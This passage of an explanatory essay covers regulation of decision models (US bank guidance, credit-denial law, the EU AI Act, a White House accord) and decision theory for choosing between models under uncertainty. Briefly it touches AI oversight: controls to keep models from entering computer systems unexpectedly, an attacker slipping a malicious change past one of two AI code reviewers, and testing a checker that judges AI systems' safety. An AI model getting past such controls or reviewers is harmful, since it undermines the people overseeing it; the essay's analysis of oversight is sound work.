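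| US law on refusing credit | No | Yes, to the applicant | No | Yes |
| EU AI Act, Articles 13 and 14 | No | Yes, to the organisation using the system | Yes | From December 2027 or August 2028 |
| White House accord with AI companies | No | No | Yes, through an outside auditor | No |

For 15 years, US supervisors judged banks' models by a 2011 letter, SR 11-7. They asked banks to check each model's design, compare its outputs with actual outcomes, and have independent experts challenge it. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other regulators replaced the letter with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. The new guidance keeps these ideas, but supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from them. They can still act if poor model management leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law.

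Under the new guidance, a bank that can't assess the theory behind a model may use measures of interpretability or compare the model with others. It could therefore validate XGBoost through tests alone, without anyone understanding how the model works. Simpler models still have some advantage, because the regulators treat complexity as a source of risk and expect more rigorous testing of complex models that matter to the business.

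The guidance does not cover simple arithmetic or fixed rules with no statistical or economic theory behind them, so it would probably not apply to a calculation like Robodebt's averaging. It also excludes generative AI and AI agents. *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, announced the same changes and withdrew separate 1997 guidance on credit scoring.

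In November the OCC (2026) gave its examiners a framework for the AI systems that the April guidance had left out. The OCC advises them to judge a system's risk by the consequences of failure, not by technical sophistication. A simple program that can move money may need stricter controls than an advanced model that only drafts internal documents. The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), notes that the framework sets no enforceable standards. ("Super intelligence" is the US government's current term for all AI.) Examiners may consider whether a bank can explain a system's decisions, has a fallback, and monitors for rare events that could cause serious harm.

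US law is stricter when a lender turns someone down. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing regulation, an applicant is entitled to the specific main reasons for the refusal, which must match the factors the lender actually used. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which then enforced these rules for many lenders, said that a model's complexity does not excuse a lender from meeting them.

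With a points-based score, a lender can easily find the reasons for a denial. It may compare the applicant with people who only just passed. If they averaged 40 points for payment history and 30 for income, and the applicant has 15 and 28, payment history is the main reason. A complex model may have no separate points to compare. Suppose it approves anyone with either a high income or a long credit history, and an applicant has neither. Either one would have been enough for approval, so the lender could defensibly name income, credit history or both. The law requires accurate reasons, but it does not settle which of several accurate explanations the applicant should get.

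The EU's AI Act covers more kinds of decision. Article 13 requires the provider of a high-risk system to make it transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that state how accurate the system is and where it may fail. Under Article 14, the people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, overrule it and stop it. The article also mentions the danger of relying on a system too much. The experiments on used cars and mammograms suggest that people do this, and that an explanation alone will not prevent it.

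Article 14 refers to a stop button that brings the system to a halt in a safe state. Simplex also requires a safe state, and both requirements are equally hard to meet when no action is safe. A hospital can switch off a system that sorts emergency patients, but somebody must then sort them by another method.

The EU has postponed these duties. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that Regulation 2026/1744 gives providers of systems in eight sensitive areas, including hiring, education and access to credit, 16 more months, until 2 December 2027. Other high-risk systems, such as AI in medical devices, have until August 2028, and the European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025), gives 2028 as the year the whole law takes effect. The duty to tell people they are dealing with an AI system has applied since 2 August 2026. The reform did not change what the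 human oversight duties require. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, regards it as mostly cosmetic because it delayed demands she considers excessive without fixing them.

For the most powerful AI models, the US government relies on voluntary commitments. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House in September 2026. According to a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027. The controls should, among other things, keep models from getting into computer systems in unexpected ways.

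The accord leaves the companies free to use models that nobody can explain. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) points out that the accord sets no deadline for the auditors' work. Audit theory suggests that an auditor also needs to know where a company's aims differ from the public's, and therefore what to test for. The auditors may start a month before there are any agreed minimum standards to test against.

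## How can an overseer work out which model to accept?

Regulators mostly leave the choice of model to the organisation that uses it. The organisation can estimate how much harm each model's mistakes would do in familiar and unfamiliar conditions, and how likely unfamiliar conditions are.

Some mistakes are worse than others, so the overseer first has to put them on one scale. Sadatsafavi, Vickers and colleagues (2024), in *The expected value of sample information calculations for external validation*, derive the scale from the risk at which a doctor would start treatment. Suppose a doctor prescribes statins, which help prevent heart attacks, to everyone with at least a 10% risk of one. At exactly 10%, nine people who would have stayed well take the drug for every one who would have had a heart attack, and the doctor thinks this is just worthwhile. The doctor therefore considers failing to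 treat someone who needs the drug nine times as bad as treating someone who doesn't.

The overseer can then drop any model that never does better than another and does worse in some conditions. Dominitz and Manski (2025) report in *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* that almost all researchers accept this step, but that it rarely leaves a single best option. The list of options should include systems that combine two models, since these may do better than either model alone.

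### The break-even chance

Suppose that the weaker model's mistakes cost 60 per thousand decisions in familiar conditions and 90 in unfamiliar ones, and the stronger model's cost 50 and 190. Let p be the chance that a decision falls in unfamiliar conditions. The expected losses are

weaker model: 60(1 − p) + 90p

stronger model: 50(1 − p) + 190p

The weaker model costs 10 more in familiar conditions and saves 100 in unfamiliar ones, so the two are equal when

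p = 10 / (10 + 100) ≈ 9%

Above 9%, the weaker model is better. The table shows how this threshold moves when the numbers change.

| Change to the example | Weaker model's losses | Stronger model's losses | Break-even chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 and 90 | 50 and 190 | 9% |
| The gap in familiar conditions doubles | 70 and 90 | 50 and 190 | 17% |
| The weaker model's structure may be wrong | 60 and 150 | 50 and 190 | 20% |
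| Audits find and repair faults in the weaker model | 55 and 85 | 50 and 190 | 5% |

The third row assumes an even chance that the weaker model's structure is wrong, in which case the model would lose 210 in unfamiliar conditions. The average loss there is then 150. If the chance that the structure is right falls below one in six, the weaker model is worse on average in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, so it is the worse choice at every value of p.

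Repairs lower the threshold only if the overseer could not have made the same repairs to the stronger model. If an audit reduced every figure in the first row by 5, the threshold would stay at 9%. The overseer should also add the cost of the audits to the weaker model's losses.

We can apply the same formula to the kidney models. The single decision tree made 27 more errors per thousand than XGBoost. If 10% of future kidneys came under unfamiliar conditions, the tree would have to make 243 fewer errors per thousand than XGBoost on those kidneys to match its overall error rate. Both models learned from the same past decisions, so we have no reason to expect that.

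The value of p depends partly on how quickly the overseer reacts. If conditions change about once every five years and a hospital takes six months to notice and replace its model, about 10% of its decisions fall in unfamiliar conditions. If it takes one month, less than 2% do. Close monitoring therefore strengthens the case for the more accurate model.

### When nobody knows the chance

An overseer who can't give a single figure for p may still be able to give a range. The stronger model is better if that range is 2% to 6%, and the weaker one is better if it is 15% to 40%. The choice is difficult only when the range includes 9%. *Coping with Inductive Risk When Theories are Underdetermined* (Manski, 2026) sets out three ways to choose in such cases.

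The overseer can choose a model in three ways. The first is to make a best guess at p and choose the model with the lowest expected loss. The second, which the statistician Abraham Wald studied, is to choose the model whose largest possible loss is smallest. The third is minimax regret, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951. A model's regret is the difference between its loss and the lowest loss any model on the list would have had in the same conditions. The overseer chooses the model whose largest regret is smallest.

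| Model | Regret in familiar conditions | Regret in unfamiliar conditions | Largest loss | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10 |
| Stronger | 0 | 100 | 190 | 100 |

The worst-case rule and minimax regret both favour the weaker model here, but they can lead to different choices. Suppose the weaker model would lose 90 in familiar conditions and 185 in unfamiliar ones. An overseer who looks only at the worst case would still choose it, losing 40 more in familiar conditions to lose 5 less in unfamiliar ones. Minimax regret would favour the stronger model. Savage called the worst-case rule "ultrapessimistic". According to *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023), a decision-maker who follows it in a certain class of problems will keep the existing policy whatever the data show.

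Minimax regret ignores evidence about how likely each condition is. With two models and two conditions, it gives the same answer as assuming that both conditions are equally likely. An overseer who used it despite good evidence that p is about 3% would lose nearly 7 more per thousand decisions than with the stronger model.

Overseers do better to use whatever they know about p. If p is between 5% and 20%, the weaker model's expected loss is at most 4.5 higher than the stronger model's, while the stronger model's is up to 12 higher than the weaker one's, so the weaker model is the more cautious choice. *Econometrics For Decision Making* (Manski, 2019) describes this kind of compromise for people who can give a range of probabilities but not a single one.

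### Splitting the decisions

An overseer can also give some decisions to each model. If a share s goes to the weaker model, the regret is 10s in familiar conditions and 100(1 − s) in unfamiliar ones. The larger of the two is smallest when they are equal, which happens at

s = 100 / (10 + 100) ≈ 91%

*Identification and Statistical Decision Theory* (Manski, 2022) gives the general formula. In this example, splitting lowers the largest regret only from 10 to 9.1, which may not justify running two systems. Splitting helps most when the two models' largest regrets are similar. If both were 50, an even split would halve the largest regret to 25. Someone who only minimises expected loss never needs to split.

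Manski (2009), in *Diversified Policy Choice with Partial Knowledge of Policy Effectiveness*, illustrates the idea with an imaginary disease that kills everyone left untreated. One of two treatments works, but nobody knows which, and taking both is fatal. If everyone gets the same treatment, either all survive or all die. If half the population gets each, exactly half survive. Manski thinks reasonable people could defend either policy.

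Splitting may be unacceptable because it treats identical people differently. Two loan applicants with the same file could get different answers because the lender had assigned them to different models. Manski points out that the applicants had equal chances beforehand, and that Americans accept random tax audits and jury selection. But the law requires people with the same income and deductions to pay the same tax, and many would expect a court or a lender to be just as consistent.

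In other cases splitting can't limit the damage, because all the decisions affect the same thing. Manski's example is carbon emissions, which affect the whole planet wherever they occur. Similarly, if a company divides its software changes between two AI reviewers, an attacker needs only one of them to approve a malicious change. Manski (2008), in *Adaptive partial policy innovation*, also makes an exception for large fixed costs, such as training staff to use two systems. A decision that occurs only once can't be split. The overseer could pick a model at random, but would bear the full consequences of whichever one was picked.

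### Missing scenarios and guessed numbers

Minimax regret depends heavily on which scenarios the overseer lists. Suppose someone adds a scenario in which fraudsters learn to exploit the weaker model, raising its loss to 250, while the stronger model's loss is 60. The weaker model's largest regret jumps from 10 to 190, so the stronger model now looks better, even if the scenario is very unlikely. Leaving out a likely scenario is just as harmful, and Manski acknowledges that decision theory does not deal with possibilities nobody has thought of.

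The overseer's choice also depends on which models are on the list. Suppose that the weaker model loses 90 in both familiar and unfamiliar conditions, while the stronger one loses 50 in familiar conditions and 140 in unfamiliar ones. Their largest regrets are 40 and 50, so the overseer chooses the weaker model. Then a vendor offers a third model that loses 30 in familiar conditions and 500 in unfamiliar ones. The overseer would not choose it, but adding it to the list raises the weaker model's largest regret to 60 and leaves the stronger model's at 50, so the overseer switches to the stronger model. The statistician Herman Chernoff considered this a very serious fault in 1954. Manski replies that the inconsistency does not matter in itself, because minimax regret need never lead to an option that another one beats in every respect. That reply is fair if the overseer draws up the list honestly,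 but a vendor could exploit the fault by adding models that nobody would buy.

The losses may also be guesses, but an overseer can test a range of values to see how much this matters. If the stronger model might lose anything from 110 to 300 in unfamiliar conditions, the break-even chance lies between 33% and about 5%. The weaker model is then the right choice if p is certainly above that range, and the stronger one if p is certainly below it. Within the range, better estimates could change the decision.

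A structural model's forecast of its own errors needs particular care, because it usually rests on the assumption that the structure is right. Manski argues that people should judge a model by how it would perform in every situation they consider possible, including those that could not occur if the model were right.

A poor model can also look safe because nobody has tested it where it will be used. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) cites a widely used model that warns hospitals about sepsis, a life-threatening condition. When outside researchers tested it, it missed 67% of patients with sepsis, even though it issued alerts for 18% of all hospital patients. An untested model doesn't deserve more trust just because it is readable, so the overseer should enter a wide range for any untested model's losses instead of the vendor's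 figure.

### Finding the missing numbers

More data of the same kind will not always narrow that range. Suppose a hospital knows what happened to 80% of its patients, and its model made a serious error in 5% of those cases. The model may have made serious errors on none of the remaining patients or on all of them, so its true error rate lies between 4% and 24%. Doubling the number of patients would not change this if the outcomes of a fifth of them were still unknown. To narrow the range, the hospital would have to trace some of the patients whose outcomes are unknown, or defend an assumption about how they differ from the rest.

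For the same reason, an overseer who wants to know the losses in unfamiliar conditions has to test the models somewhere unfamiliar. The transfer errors economists have measured give a rough idea of what to expect, but a trial at a hospital with different patients and equipment would be better. Gechter and colleagues note that methods with different forecasts may still lead to the same policy choice. The trial should therefore compare the results of decisions based on each model, as well as the accuracy of its predictions.

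Often the overseer can compare the models by running both on every case and acting on only one. This works for predicting rain, but not for lending, because a lender never learns whether an applicant it refused would have repaid. In cases like lending, the overseer has to let each model make some real decisions.

Manski shows how to do this in stages, with an invented example about schools. Under the existing curriculum, students complete an average of 2.7 years of high school out of four. Nobody knows how well a new programme would work, so the average under it could be anything from 0 to 4. The share of students who should enter the new programme to minimise the largest regret is

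(best case for the new programme − existing result) / (best case − worst case)

This is (4 − 2.7) / (4 − 0), or 32.5%. A year later, 90% of those students have completed their first year, so the average must be between 0.9 and 3.9. The share for the next group of students rises to 40%. It then rises to 50%, to 70%, and to 100% once the school knows that the average is 3.1.

A third of all cases would be a large first stage for an untested medical model, but the formula gives a smaller share when the possible harm is greater. If a model might save 5 lives or cause 95 deaths, the first stage would cover only 5% of patients. The overseer should also include some unusual sites early, because a model that succeeds at ten similar hospitals may fail at one unlike them.

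### What an audit is worth

An audit can improve the choice between two models only if some possible result would change it. Return to the example in which the weaker model's structure is as likely to be wrong as right, and let p be 15%. The expected losses per thousand decisions are

weaker model: 64.5 if its structure is right, 82.5 if it is wrong, 73.5 on average

stronger model: 71

Without an audit, the overseer should choose the stronger model. An audit that always revealed whether the structure was right would let the overseer switch to the weaker model half the time, lowering the average loss per thousand decisions by 3.25, to (64.5 + 71) / 2 = 67.75. A less reliable audit, which passes 90% of correct structures and 20% of wrong ones, would lower it by about 1.8.

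If p were 5%, the stronger model would be better even if the weaker one's structure were right. The audit could not then change the choice, although it might still find faults to repair. The overseer should write down beforehand which results would change the decision, and skip the audit if none would.

The value of an audit also depends on how many decisions it will affect. *Value of Information Analysis for External Validation of Risk Prediction Models* (Sadatsafavi, Lee and colleagues, 2022) examines a model that predicts a patient's risk of dying within 30 days of a heart attack, so that doctors can treat high-risk patients more aggressively. In data from 500 patients, using the model seemed better than treating everyone aggressively, but there was a 24% chance that it was worse. Removing this doubt would be worth as much as correctly treating one more high-risk patient in every 2,000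 decisions. That is about 400 patients a year across the United States, but only one every ten years in a hospital that sees 200 heart attacks a year. It therefore makes more sense for a national body to pay for such a study than for each hospital to run its own.

No real study removes all doubt, so 400 patients a year is an upper limit. The 2024 paper by Sadatsafavi and colleagues shows how to calculate the value of a study of a given size before running it, using a small pilot or experts' estimates. Their method covers only the uncertainty from having too few patients, not the risk that the patients in the study differ from those the model will be used on.

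### A routine decision and an irreversible one

Suppose a hospital wants a model to decide which of 200,000 scans a year its radiologists should read first. The losses are the same as in the original example. Conditions rarely change, and the hospital checks the model's accuracy every month, so p is about 2%. This is well below 9%, so the hospital should choose the stronger model. Compared with the weaker one, it avoids losses equivalent to 7.8 ordinary mistakes per thousand decisions, or 1,560 a year. An audit of the weaker model's structure would not change the choice, so the hospital should spend the money on its monthly checks instead.

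Now suppose an AI laboratory wants a model to judge whether a new AI system is safe enough to release for anyone to download. The laboratory can't take the system back once people have copied it. The new system will probably be more capable than any the checker has seen, so p is close to 100%. This favours the weaker checker only if its structure is right, and nobody can yet show that for a model that checks AI systems. The laboratory makes too few such decisions to estimate losses per thousand, and it can't split a single release between two checkers.

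The laboratory can, however, delay the release as a safe fallback. If publishing a dangerous system is 100 times as bad as holding back a safe one, the laboratory should publish only if the chance of danger is below about 1%. Suppose that one system in ten is dangerous before checking, and that the checker approves every safe one. To meet the 1% threshold, the checker can miss at most 9% of the dangerous systems. For the laboratory to be 95% confident of this, the checker would need to catch 32 out of 32 test systems known to be dangerous and similar to those the laboratory might really build.

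If publishing a dangerous system is 1,000 times as bad, the checker would have to catch all 332 out of 332 test systems. The laboratory is unlikely to have that many realistic ones, so it would need other evidence, such as a good understanding of how the checker works. A weaker checker could be the better choice if it is the only one that can provide this evidence. If neither checker can, the laboratory should delay the release.
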